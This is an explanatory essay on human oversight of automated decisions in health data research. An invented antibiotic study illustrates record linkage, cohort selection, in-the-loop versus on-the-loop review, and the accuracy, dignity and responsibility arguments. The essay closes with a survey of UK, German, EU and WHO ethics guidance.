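# Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in Data Science and Health Data Projects

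## What counts as an automated decision in a health data project, and what is human oversight?

Human oversight of an automated decision means that people monitor what a program decides, judge the result and can step in to change it. The question of when to do this comes up at almost every stage of a health data project. These projects take records that hospitals and clinics collected during care and use them for another purpose, usually research. This is called secondary use. One project may draw on millions of records, far more than any team could read, so programs do much of the sorting. They match records that belong to the same patient, select who enters a study and extract diagnoses from doctors' notes. Sometimes they also decide who may see the data.

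An automated decision is a choice that a program makes about a person, a record or a request, using rules or a learned model, whether or not someone later confirms it. Even a line of code that drops every patient without a recorded birth date makes an automated decision about each of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines the term just as broadly. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes systems that run on predefined rules as well as those that use artificial intelligence.

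### One study from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants to know which of two antibiotics, A or B, does more damage to the kidneys. The study is invented, but its steps are ordinary. The team plans to use five years of records from four hospitals to compare how many patients on each drug had a sudden loss of kidney function. It also wants to build a model that predicts which patients are most at risk.

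Before any of this begins, a research ethics committee, which examines research involving people, reviews the plan. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board. The team then applies for the data to a data access committee, which reviews requests and decides whether to grant access, according to GA4GH, an alliance that develops standards for sharing genomic and health data. Even at this stage, a computer program may compare the purpose stated in the application with the uses that the dataset's terms allow, then either approve the request or pass it to the committee.

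Once it has permission, the team works inside a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse sensitive records without removing them. The next step is linkage. Four hospitals may have given the same woman four different patient numbers, so a program compares names, birth dates and postcodes to decide which records are hers. A false match can add a stranger's kidney disease to her record, while a missed match can hide the fact that she fell ill again and went to another hospital.

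The team then needs to find its patients, who are adults who received A or B for at least three days and had healthy kidneys beforehand. In a real hospital, this is not a simple search. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the records at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, where the data dictionary for the basic record system alone covers more than 150 tables and 2,000 documented fields. A doctor's order for a drug and the record of someone giving it are different pieces of data, so a program that reads the orders will include patients who never received a dose.

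Some facts appear only in free text. A program that extracts them might read "father on dialysis" and record the patient as having kidney disease, which would wrongly exclude them from the study. The team's model then gives each patient a probability of kidney damage, and a cut-off divides patients into high and low risk.

Last, the team wants to take its results out of the secure data environment. One table shows two patients over 95 at the smallest hospital, and someone in that town could probably name them. Output checking means inspecting results for personal information before they leave the environment. A program can do part of it, for instance by blocking any table with a count below ten.

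### Rules, learned models and agents

These programs reach their outputs in different ways, which affects what a reviewer can look for. With a fixed rule, a person has written down every condition, such as excluding anyone under 18 or blocking any count below ten. A reviewer can read the rule and challenge it. Any error in the rule affects every record it applies to in the same way.

A learned model gets its behaviour from data. To build the note-reading program, people might label a few thousand notes as showing kidney disease or not, then train a model on those labels. If the model wrongly labels a note as showing kidney disease because it mentions "father on dialysis", reviewers can't find the cause by reading the code, because no one wrote a rule for it. They have to check the model's labels against people's own readings of the notes.

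This difference has legal consequences in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), software that only follows fixed human-written instructions falls outside the EU's AI Act. One example in the guidelines is a database search for all customers who bought a certain product last month, and a search for all patients who received antibiotic A is the same sort of program. Expert systems, which draw conclusions from medical knowledge that specialists have encoded, fall inside the Act. The distinction matters less for the patients in the study, because a badly written search can miss a thousand of them as easily as a badly trained model can.

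A language-model agent adds a further difficulty. It is a program built around a large language model, which is a model trained on vast amounts of text. It works through a task in steps, writing code, running it, reading the output and choosing what to do next. In the system that Li and colleagues built, a single agent takes on five roles in turn, from interpreting the study protocol to analysing the outcomes, and investigators can inspect the selected patients, or cohort, before confirming it. The agent makes dozens of small choices about which table to use, which of several timestamps marks the start of treatment and how to join one record to another, and a wrong choice may not produce an error message.

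Li and colleagues tested how often programs that run successfully also produce correct results. They gave agents 48 cohort-building runs on an artificial database of 1,024 tables, with one clarification of the requirements along the way. Programs from an adapted version of HealthFlow, another research agent, ran successfully in 41 of the 48, but only one run got all five required outputs right. In 23 of the successful runs, the program found no patients at all, which any reviewer would notice. The remaining 17 are more worrying because their outputs were complete and readable, but at least one was wrong. The team's own system, which receives written guidance on local data at each step, got everything right in 44 of 48 runs. The team designed the test and adapted HealthFlow, so the size of that lead deserves some caution, but the 17 plausible failures are a concern regardless of how the two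 systems compare.

### When a recommendation is really a decision

A decision is fully automated when a program's output takes effect without anyone acting on it. In decision support, a program recommends and a person formally decides. The same software can do either. For example, a linkage program makes the decision if it merges every pair of records scoring above a threshold, and supports the decision if it lists likely pairs for a clerk to confirm. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that recommendations become decisions when they apply automatically.

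A clerk who reviews 3,000 pairs of records a day has less than ten seconds for each. If the clerk accepts the program's recommendation for 2,995 of them, a person has formally made every decision, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the review added anything, since the program may have been right 2,995 times. That depends on whether the clerk catches the program's errors. If the clerk accepts those too, the records end up exactly as they would have without the review. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term from earlier work by Wagner, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were running on its own.

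A program meant to support decisions can also end up making them. The clerk sees only the pairs on the list, so when the program scores two records as unrelated, that decision takes effect without anyone reviewing it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's output because a program produced it. It also includes overlooking something because the program did not detect it.

Meaningful human involvement is the usual term for review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome. The hurried clerk's review falls short of this. Courts and regulators have their own tests for meaningful involvement.

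### Review and override

Review means that a person examines an automated output, before or after it takes effect. Override means that a person replaces or stops the output. Many reviews leave the output unchanged, and they still count as reviews as long as the reviewer could have replaced or stopped it.

The EDPS says human oversight requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation gives someone the job and trains them for it. A project can't rely on a researcher happening to spot an odd number.

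Gaube and colleagues list override as one of several interventions. An overseer can also halt a process, flag a case, send it to someone more senior, or have the system retrained or redesigned. In the antibiotic study, a data manager who separates two wrongly merged patients has overridden one output. An investigator who notices the "father on dialysis" mistake should stop the program, fix it and run all the notes again, because it has probably made the same mistake in other notes. With agents, an overseer may be able to make a correction by typing a sentence. *CohortFlow* (2026) presents an agent for selecting patients that takes corrections in ordinary language and updates the affected part of the study's specification.

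A system can also pass a case to a person instead of deciding it, usually because its confidence is low. This is called deferral. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will happen automatically. A system without an explicit handover mechanism may keep making decisions even when it has registered high uncertainty.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual terms for these arrangements describe the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a program takes in data and produces an output. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, outputs take effect automatically while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the first a gate and the second a switch. When the person is away, work stops at a gate but continues with a switch. A program that waits for approval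 is therefore a gate, while one that goes ahead unless someone vetoes it within thirty seconds is a switch, even if the two look similar on a screen.

A human in command decides whether to use the program at all, for which purposes, and how much discretion the staff keep. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes in this role the power not to use a system in a given situation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar role, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review overall performance. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term "out of the loop" for a system that runs with no direct human input.

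The antibiotic study could use several of these forms of oversight at once. An investigator is in the loop when no analysis starts until they confirm the patient list the agent drafted. A data manager is on the loop when they watch the match rate as the linkage program merges records overnight and can halt the program. The hospitals' steering group is in command when it decides that the note-reading program may extract kidney disease but not psychiatric diagnoses.

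Writers use the labels inconsistently. In the clinical trial examples in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), a human is in the loop when a program screens candidates for a trial, and on the loop when a program processes reports of non-serious side effects and flags those it cannot handle. Their example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the recommendations of a program that predicts safety risks. Baum and Laux would call that a gate if nothing happens until the researcher acts. Someone reading a study protocol will learn more from the lunch question than from any of these labels.

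None of these positions guarantees that anyone is paying attention. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, people who approve every decision start rubber-stamping when volume is high, people who monitor the system lose vigilance, and people who review only overall performance notice harm to individuals late. Baum and Laux argue that routine sign-off is not oversight at all. In their view, a person whose click the process requires is part of that process, while an overseer stands outside it, prepared and able to correct it. One person can hold both roles, with some loss of independence. This is normal with agents, which ask their own users for permission as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says this blurs "the line between user and overseer". For example, the investigator who wrote the agent's instructions and wants the study finished also confirms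 the agent's patient list.

### Before, during and after

Oversight can happen before a program goes into use, while it is operating, or after its decisions have taken effect. In the antibiotic study the possibilities look like this:

| Step | Before use | During operation | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting access | The committee sets which requests a program may approve | A member decides the requests that the program defers | The committee audits past approvals and can withdraw access |
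| Linking records | The team chooses the match threshold | A clerk judges the uncertain pairs | The team samples merged records and separates false matches |
| Selecting patients | Investigators agree on what counts as "received the drug" | An investigator inspects the cohort before confirming it | An analyst traces a strange result back to the wrong table |
| Extracting facts from notes | The team tests the program on notes that people have read | A nurse reads the notes where confidence is low | The team rereads a sample and reruns the program if needed |
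| Predicting risk | The team tests the model on patients it has not seen | A clinician questions a score that does not fit the patient | Analysts look for groups in which the model does badly |
| Releasing results | The environment's staff set the minimum count | A checker inspects each table before it leaves | Staff investigate a disclosure and tighten the rule |

Baum and Laux distinguish the last two columns by whether the review can still prevent an effect, not by when it takes place. If a checker reviews a week's tables on Friday and none are released before then, the review belongs in the middle column because the checker can still stop each table. The EDPS considers this middle period the one where oversight can matter most, for the same reason.

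Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer who watches performance across many cases and eventually retrains the model. Systemic oversight, which happens later, can catch faults that appear only across many cases. For example, a reviewer could not tell from any single record that a note-reading program misses kidney disease slightly more often at one hospital.

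How much a project can leave to later review depends on whether it can undo the decision. If two patients' records are wrongly merged, the team can separate them and rerun the analysis in a few days, but it cannot recall a table that has left the secure data environment and been published in a journal.

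## Why should a person be able to review or overrule an algorithm?

When a project cannot undo a wrong decision, an obvious reason to have someone check decisions first is that people catch errors. Philosophers and lawyers give other reasons. A patient may deserve to have her own case judged individually, or to be heard by someone who can answer her, and someone should be responsible if things go wrong. Writers often treat these arguments as one, but each supports a different kind of review and has different weaknesses.

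### Accuracy and the broken leg

One argument for human review is that it makes decisions more accurate. Its premises are that programs make mistakes, partly because they lack facts that a person can find out, and that a reviewer who has those facts will correct some of the mistakes.

A person may know a relevant fact that an algorithm doesn't take into account. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula based on a professor's age, academic field and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula was built properly, but it leaves out recent fractures because they are too rare. A sensible person would therefore disregard its prediction.

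Suppose a hospital uses the model from the invented antibiotic study to decide which patients get daily kidney tests, and the model puts one woman at low risk. She tells the ward pharmacist that she has been taking large doses of ibuprofen for her back, which her record doesn't mention because she bought it at a supermarket. Ibuprofen can damage the kidneys, especially alongside other drugs that do the same, so the pharmacist should order the tests despite the low-risk rating.

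Meehl thought such cases were uncommon. In a 1957 paper, he pointed out that the broken leg is unusual because anyone can verify it, its effect on walking is close to certain, and nobody needs a psychological theory to connect the two. A clinician who overrules a formula because a patient seems well motivated has none of these advantages. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones.

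A reviewer can introduce more errors than she corrects. If a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients and she reviews all 1,000, she might correct 40 of the errors but also change 60 of the 900 correct outputs, because those patients looked like exceptions too. The ward would then have 120 errors instead of 100, even though she could point to 40 patients she helped.

More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

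*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

If the model is wrong 10% of the time, *c* has to be more than nine times *s*, and if it is wrong 2% of the time, more than 49 times *s*. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from helping to harming as the model improves.

This count treats all errors as equally serious, but they rarely are. If the 60 spoiled outputs led to unnecessary blood tests and the 40 corrections caught kidney damage that staff would otherwise have missed, the ward should keep its reviewer. A project must decide which errors matter most before it can tell whether review helps.

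Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, objects on moral grounds that if a program makes fewer mistakes than the people who overrule it, their overrides harm the people it serves. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes after community pressure and went back to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate. A lower hit rate means crews dig up more sound pipes while households with defective ones wait. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

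The objection refutes the claim that review always helps, but it does not show that the pharmacist was wrong to override the model. She had a fact that the model lacked, she could ask questions to confirm it, and she knew what ibuprofen does to kidneys. Accuracy is a good reason to allow overrides like hers, but a much weaker reason to allow overrides based on a feeling that this patient is different. How often reviewers improve results in practice needs to be tested.

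### Individual justice

A patient might accept that the model is right more often than any pharmacist and still object that it learned from other people's data and the hospital applied the result to her.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a version of this complaint. Individual justice is the idea that each case deserves an assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Because a learned model works by generalising from earlier cases, Binns concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. More data about the patient would not change this, since a model that uses 200 facts instead of ten still compares her with a group, though a narrower one.

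People objected to judging individuals by group statistics long before machine learning. The psychologist Gordon Allport, in a passage that Meehl quotes, objected to drawing a conclusion about one particular delinquent from the fact that 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. Taken strictly, though, his objection would also require a patient choosing between two operations to ignore their death rates, because she will have the chosen operation only once. She would be foolish to do that if one operation kills 2% of patients and the other kills 20%.

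People also generalise from past cases. A doctor who says "you don't look like someone whose kidneys will fail" is comparing the patient with former patients, who are probably fewer than those the model used and are remembered less accurately. Huq adds that a program can use detailed evidence about an individual, while a person may rely on group statistics. Binns can still make the narrower claim that a person can recognise a reason that no earlier case contained, though a busy reviewer may not do so.

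Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to work out when evidence about a group is good enough. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend believes it because she has just looked. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been red. Huq sees no general objection to using statistics for predictions, but holding someone responsible for a past act may require evidence like the friend's.

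A medical record contains both predictions and statements of fact. A risk score is a prediction, so statistical evidence is enough. "This patient smokes" is a statement of fact, and a program that fills in a missing smoking status from age, sex and postcode has only statistical evidence for it. The guess may be good enough for calculating an average across 100,000 people. But a surgeon may act on what an individual patient's record says, so the patient can reasonably insist that someone ask her whether she smokes.

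Judging each case on its merits also has a drawback, because similar people may be treated differently. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very simple algorithm. Differences in sentencing between judges then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

Consistency isn't straightforward either, since someone has to decide which cases are alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that where society is already unjust, algorithms operating without human oversight compare cases too crudely. Two patients may each have had one blood test in five years, one because she was well and the other because she couldn't take time off work. A model that uses only the number of tests treats them as the same. A reviewer could discover the difference by talking to them. An analyst could also discover it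 by comparing the model's errors across groups, and the analyst's correction would apply to every patient.

### Dignity and the right to be heard

*Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) uses Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* to explain the dehumanisation that European rules on automated decisions address. In the novel, an unreasonable authority arrests Joseph K., and he spends the rest of the book trying to deal with it.

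The argument from dignity starts from the premise that people can give and understand reasons, and deserve treatment that respects this. When a decision matters to someone, she should be able to put her side to whoever makes it and get an answer. A second premise is that a program can't give her that answer. This is harder to defend now that language models can question a patient and produce a fluent explanation. But a patient can't hold a program to its explanation or complain that it ignored her, so she needs a person who can stand by the decision or change it.

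A person can sign a decision without properly reviewing the evidence. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for a program to draft rulings on unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and evidence, cutting the work on each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review every draft and sign it if they agreed. The claimant would get a hearing and a signed ruling, but a referee with five minutes could hardly read a long transcript, let alone explain why the evidence fell short.

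Huq doubts that dignity favours human decisions. The word is vague, and one survey found that Supreme Court justices used it in five senses. Facing a powerful stranger who judges you in a few minutes can be humiliating, and some people prefer a machine. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot said it was easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Huq also suggests that the wish for a human decision-maker may be a habit our children won't share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* makes a similar prediction about public preferences.

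These are good objections to requiring a human decision for everyone. A patient who would rather report her drinking on a form than to a nurse should be able to do so. The objections are weaker when a patient asks for a person, and a prediction about what her grandchildren will prefer doesn't address her request. Huq also admits having no complete reply to one version of the argument, which holds that the state's claim to people's loyalty depends on their taking part in decisions about them.

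The reviewer also has to listen to the patient. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, a report for the Council of Europe, Mittelstadt (2021) warns that AI placed between doctor and patient may lead both to discuss health only in measurable terms. A clinician who checks a risk score against the record without speaking to the woman taking ibuprofen has not heard her account of her health.

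### Someone to answer for the outcome

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias asks who is responsible when a learning machine does harm. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. This works well enough for ordinary products. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Neither had control, so it is unfair to hold either responsible, a problem Matthias calls the responsibility gap.

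Matthias gives the example of a program designed to find lung cancer cells in biopsy images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but accepted more false alarms. A false alarm may cause a healthy patient months of fear and expense, even though the programmers did the best they could and the program's limits were known beforehand.

An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias replies that the program is needed only because no expert is available. This argument is less convincing for a hospital that employs pathologists and uses the program to save their time. The premise about control is also weaker when developers stop a model from learning before they release it. They may not be able to explain each output, but they can measure how often the model is wrong and then answer for the decision to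 use it.

Adding a reviewer doesn't close the gap by itself. If responsibility requires control, a reviewer without real control isn't responsible for the decision, even if they are convenient to blame. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define real control. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, where "meaningful human control" had become a popular demand without a detailed definition, but they meant their account to apply more widely. In their view, having a person in the loop isn't enough, because that person's whole job might be to press a button when a light comes on.

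Their account has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and moral reasons. Their example of failure is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It did well on its pictures but would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The kidney model could go wrong in the same way. If doctors order a particular test when they are already worried, the model may learn to predict their worry and so miss the patients nobody has worried about yet.

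Tracing means that people can follow an outcome back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who can properly bear responsibility for it. That person may not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink and drive. If a case of kidney damage is missed, people might trace the error beyond the pharmacist on duty to the group that chose the model's cut-off.

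These conditions do not require a person to approve every output. A hospital could largely meet them by testing the model for shortcuts like the snow, choosing the cut-off deliberately and naming someone who understands both. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. The other three arise when people cannot explain their own part, when the public cannot get an account from an institution, and when those who build or use a system feel no duty to prevent harm.

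### The dispute over a right to a human decision

Some lawyers want to turn these reasons into an individual right. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a version of this right, and Shany (2023) examines how one might justify a new human right of this kind. Huq's article is the most detailed case against such a right. Huq argues that because people design every program, a right to a human decision is meaningful only if a person makes a judgment after the program has classified someone.

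The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor's, which the data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. It seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should be able to reach such an official.

Huq argues against a right to human review by imagining a group of "Elizabeth Taylors", applicants whom the program has correctly refused but who appeal anyway. Wealth, education and confidence may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the claim. The official reviewing an appeal can't always tell a true story from a false one, and if one of them wins, a needier applicant may lose the place. If the program lacks a relevant fact, its owners should add it for everyone, and handling appeals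 one at a time may delay that. Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, supported by audits and testing of the whole system.

How well this applies to health data depends on whether the reviewer can check what people report. A patient who says that her father, not she, had dialysis gains little by lying, and a nurse can read the original note. A patient who exaggerates her symptoms to move up a transplant list is much closer to an Elizabeth Taylor. Individual appeals can also help repair the system by revealing what needs fixing, and Huq accepts that they might help in this way. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to oversight of whole systems.

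Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that showing people decide badly doesn't show that machines should replace them, because decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq's article is compatible with this view, since it concerns only government decisions made in large numbers, with plenty of past data, and excludes questions with an ethical element. Many medical decisions have an ethical element. A model can estimate the chance that antibiotic A will damage a patient's kidneys, but whether a faster cure is worth that risk depends partly on what the patient cares about.

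Some critics of this right want to keep people involved by other means. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the GDPR's version has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and calls for legal mechanisms that foster human agency. Lazcoz and de Hert would treat human intervention less as a personal right than as a duty of the organisation, which would have to show that its reviewers make a meaningful contribution. This would help patients who never learn that a program made a decision about them and so would never appeal.

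### A decision about a patient and a decision about a dataset

If tests on the ward show that pharmacists' overrides make the kidney predictions slightly less accurate overall, the hospital should, on accuracy grounds, limit overrides to cases where the pharmacist can check a fact that the model lacks. It would have no accuracy-based reason to have a pharmacist approve every score.

A patient who has been refused daily tests can ask to speak to someone who will listen, explain the decision and correct her record if it is wrong, even if most of these conversations change nothing. Giving that person authority to change the outcome will cause some errors, but the hospital can limit them by requiring a reason for each override. It also matters who would be harmed by a mistake. A patient who insists on a doctor's judgment about her own treatment takes most of the risk herself if the doctor is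 less accurate than the model, but if she is competing for the last intensive care bed, the mistake may harm another patient.

When the linkage program in the antibiotic study matches a woman's records, the research team isn't giving or refusing her anything. She probably doesn't know that the program exists, and a hearing about whether two records match would do little for her dignity. Individual justice is also a weak reason for review here, because the study needs a good estimate for a whole population and can tolerate some wrong matches.

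The team can protect accuracy without a person reading every pair. A clerk can check a sample, and the team can focus on errors that would change the result. A few hundred random false matches in a million may hardly affect the comparison between the antibiotics. A smaller number of missed matches could distort it more if they all involve women who changed their surnames, because those women's later kidney problems would be missing from the study.

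Investigators also remain responsible for the study's findings. If they wrongly report that antibiotic A is safe, doctors may prescribe it to people whose records were never in the dataset. Investigators therefore have to be able to explain how the program matched records and why the team accepted its error rate. Someone who clicked "approve" on 3,000 pairs of records a day might not be able to.

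An error in a study's data can also affect a patient's care after the study ends. If the team sends its linked records back to the hospitals for use in care, a false match may put a stranger's diagnosis of kidney disease in the woman's notes. A doctor may then refuse her a drug she could safely take, and she will need someone who can look at the record, hear her explanation and separate the two patients' records.

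## What do data ethics reports say about human oversight?

Since 2019, professional bodies, governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) have told people who work with data to keep humans in charge of what their programs decide. They state similar principles but give different practical advice. A team following one report may schedule regular reviews of its model, while a team following another has a person make each important decision. None of the reports is law, though some recommend new laws.

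### Responsibility that a data scientist keeps

Data scientists on a health project might start with *A Guide for Ethical Data Science* (2019). The last of its five themes is accountability and oversight. The Royal Statistical Society and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, two British professional bodies, wrote the guide for their members after holding workshops with data scientists in 2018.

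Members considering handing a decision to a program should first understand the possible consequences and be able to explain them. They keep all their individual responsibilities after handing it over. In the invented antibiotic study, an analyst who lets a program decide which patients already had kidney disease is still responsible for the patients it wrongly leaves out, even if the program misread "father on dialysis".

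Most of the guide's advice on oversight concerns the model over its lifetime. A team should decide how to monitor the model, for example by setting review points and requiring sign-off. It should also agree who is responsible for approving the model, reviewing it and checking its quality in the longer term. A review after six months might show that one hospital has changed how it records birth dates, so the linkage program now misses matches it used to find. Every model should have a clear owner and a plan for updating or retiring it.

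The team should also set operating constraints, or limits on what the system can do, in both the software and its documentation. For example, the team could program the linkage software not to merge two records with birth dates more than a year apart, or not to run on data from a hospital where nobody has tested it.

None of this requires anyone to look at individual outputs. A manager can approve the linkage program without seeing any of the record pairs it later merges. That is workable for a dataset of millions of records, but the team still has to decide how many pairs someone should check.

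The statement about individual responsibility raises the same problem of control as the debate over responsibility gaps. A junior analyst, for example, may have no power to stop a model that her manager wants to use. In their guide, the Royal Statistical Society and Institute and Faculty of Actuaries advise leaders to set clear lines of responsibility and encourage practitioners to speak up about possible harm. But the guide is voluntary and creates no new obligations, so the manager is free to ignore it even if the analyst points to it.

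### How the UK government's advice became more specific

The September 2020 version of the UK government's *Data Ethics Framework* consists largely of questions for public sector teams to answer as they plan, run and evaluate a project. One question, "How sufficient is the current human oversight of the automated project?", comes near the end, among questions about whether the project still benefits the public. Another, on governance, is how the team would end a project that stopped being ethical.

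Teams also score themselves from 0 to 5 on accountability and other principles. A score of 3 or less may mean that the project needs more checks, and the team should discuss it with a team leader, ethics board or data ethics lead.

The question about oversight sets no standard for "sufficient". Suppose two teams use the same linkage program, but one has a clerk who checks 200 pairs a month and the other has nobody checking. Both could call their oversight sufficient and give themselves a 4 for accountability. Teams also have a reason to score themselves generously, because a low score means more work.

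As of December 2025, the UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* requires that people be able to monitor and influence a system even if it is fully automated. It says teams should record how much of the process is automated and how much people control, and name those responsible for oversight and for managing risks. Teams should also avoid fully automated decisions that could significantly affect individuals or groups, and have a person make the final decision in these cases.

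The record is easy to produce and probably more useful than it sounds. For the antibiotic study, it might show that the linkage program merges 94% of matching pairs by itself and sends the other 6% to a clerk, and that a nurse reads 500 of the two million notes labeled by another program. A reader can then see that no person checks the automatic merges or the rest of the notes.

The government also lists roles that a project must fill. A senior responsible owner takes on the project's main risks, a data owner answers for the quality of a dataset and access to it, and an AI asset owner answers for a model's predictions and other outputs. The people accountable need enough technical knowledge and the authority to make changes. This partly helps the junior analyst, because someone with the power to stop the model is now named as accountable for it.

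Having a person make the final decision is harder to put into practice, partly because the oversight advice doesn't define "significantly". Refusing a patient daily kidney tests probably affects them significantly. Merging two records in a research database probably doesn't, unless the merged record goes back to a hospital that treats the patient.

A person can make the final decision in name only, as when a hurried clerk confirms matched pairs. For risky or high-impact uses, the UK government recommends that the person or team in the loop be able to identify risks and intervene. To follow this recommendation, a project would have to give the clerk fewer pairs or more time.

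#### The chatbot exception

In the same list of instructions, the government tells teams that use large language models to have someone check the outputs for errors and bias. It concedes that people typically can't review every answer a chatbot gives. Teams should weigh the harm that wrong answers could do against the benefits of the system. If the risk is high, it might be best not to use a chatbot. In other cases a team can reduce the risk, for instance by making it easy to reach a human agent when the chatbot malfunctions or can't help.

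Offering a human agent is a sensible concession, but it only helps users who realise they need one. Suppose a hospital's chatbot wrongly tells a patient that she can withdraw her records from an antibiotic study after publication. The answer is polite and fluent, so she has no reason to ask for a person. The hospital would have to find the error itself by reading a sample of conversations, or prevent it by stopping the chatbot from answering questions about withdrawal.

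The government's only example is chatbots, but the same problem of volume affects much of data science. For instance, no nurse can read two million notes, so a team that wants to label them with a language model must also either accept some unseen errors or not use the model.

### Grading the harm and the influence of the program

Germany's federal government set up a Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 and gave it a year to propose ethical benchmarks and specific recommendations. The Data Ethics Commission (2019) wanted stricter oversight of systems with greater potential for harm, judged by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Severity depends on factors such as the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole. Likelihood depends partly on the system's role in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the effects.

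The Commission proposed five levels. Systems at Level 1 have little or no potential for harm and need no special measures. At Level 2, operators might have to publish a risk assessment, and regulators might check the system after it goes into use. Level 3 systems might need a licence before use. At Level 4, regulators might also need a live connection to the system to monitor it continuously. The Commission said the law should ban Level 5 systems, at least in part.

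The overseer in this scheme is usually a regulator. Clerks and doctors who review individual cases hardly appear in it, because the Commission was addressing lawmakers and wanted an EU regulation on algorithmic systems. A project team can still use the criteria. Under them, the linkage program might belong at Level 1 or 2 while its output stays inside the study. It would move to a higher level if hospitals began treating patients based on the merged records.

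The Commission also pointed out that a system can harm people who have no connection with the data it processes. In the antibiotic study, those people are future patients who would receive a drug that the team wrongly reported as safe. A team that asks only how a program affects the people in its dataset will underestimate the harm the program could do.

Besides grading systems by harm, the Data Ethics Commission graded decisions by how much the program influences them:

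- An algorithm-based decision is a human decision that draws on information from a program. A pharmacist who considers a risk score alongside her own questions to the patient makes a decision of this kind.
- An algorithm-driven decision is a human decision in which the program's output restricts the person's real ability to decide. The hurried clerk's decisions belong here.
- An algorithm-determined decision takes effect automatically, like the rule that blocks any table with a count below ten.

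The middle grade, algorithm-driven decisions, is a useful category that covers much the same ground as the "quasi-automation" European regulators later warned about. Whether a decision falls into this grade depends on working conditions as much as on software. A clerk may make algorithm-based decisions on a quiet Monday and algorithm-driven ones on Friday, when 9,000 pairs are waiting. If the project's documents record only that "a clerk confirms each pair", they will not show this change.

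The Commission thought that programs that inform or steer people can have almost as much influence as fully automatic ones. It therefore recommended extra protection for people affected by decisions made with these programs too. It also wanted operators of sensitive applications to log each run of any software that may cause lasting harm. With such a log, a hospital that found a false match could identify the version of the linkage program that made it and check the same run for other false matches.

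In its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence said teams could choose to put a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. The group added that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

The team behind the note-reading program can therefore make up for the two million notes nobody reads by testing the program carefully beforehand. Nurses might read 2,000 notes and compare their answers with the program's labels. The team would learn little from this test about a fifth hospital that joined later and used different abbreviations, so it would have to test again.

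### WHO's advice on health

WHO published six principles for AI in health in 2021, and the first is to protect human autonomy. ITU (2022), the edition published by the UN's telecommunications agency, says that humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions. The amount of oversight may depend on the risk, but oversight should always be meaningful.

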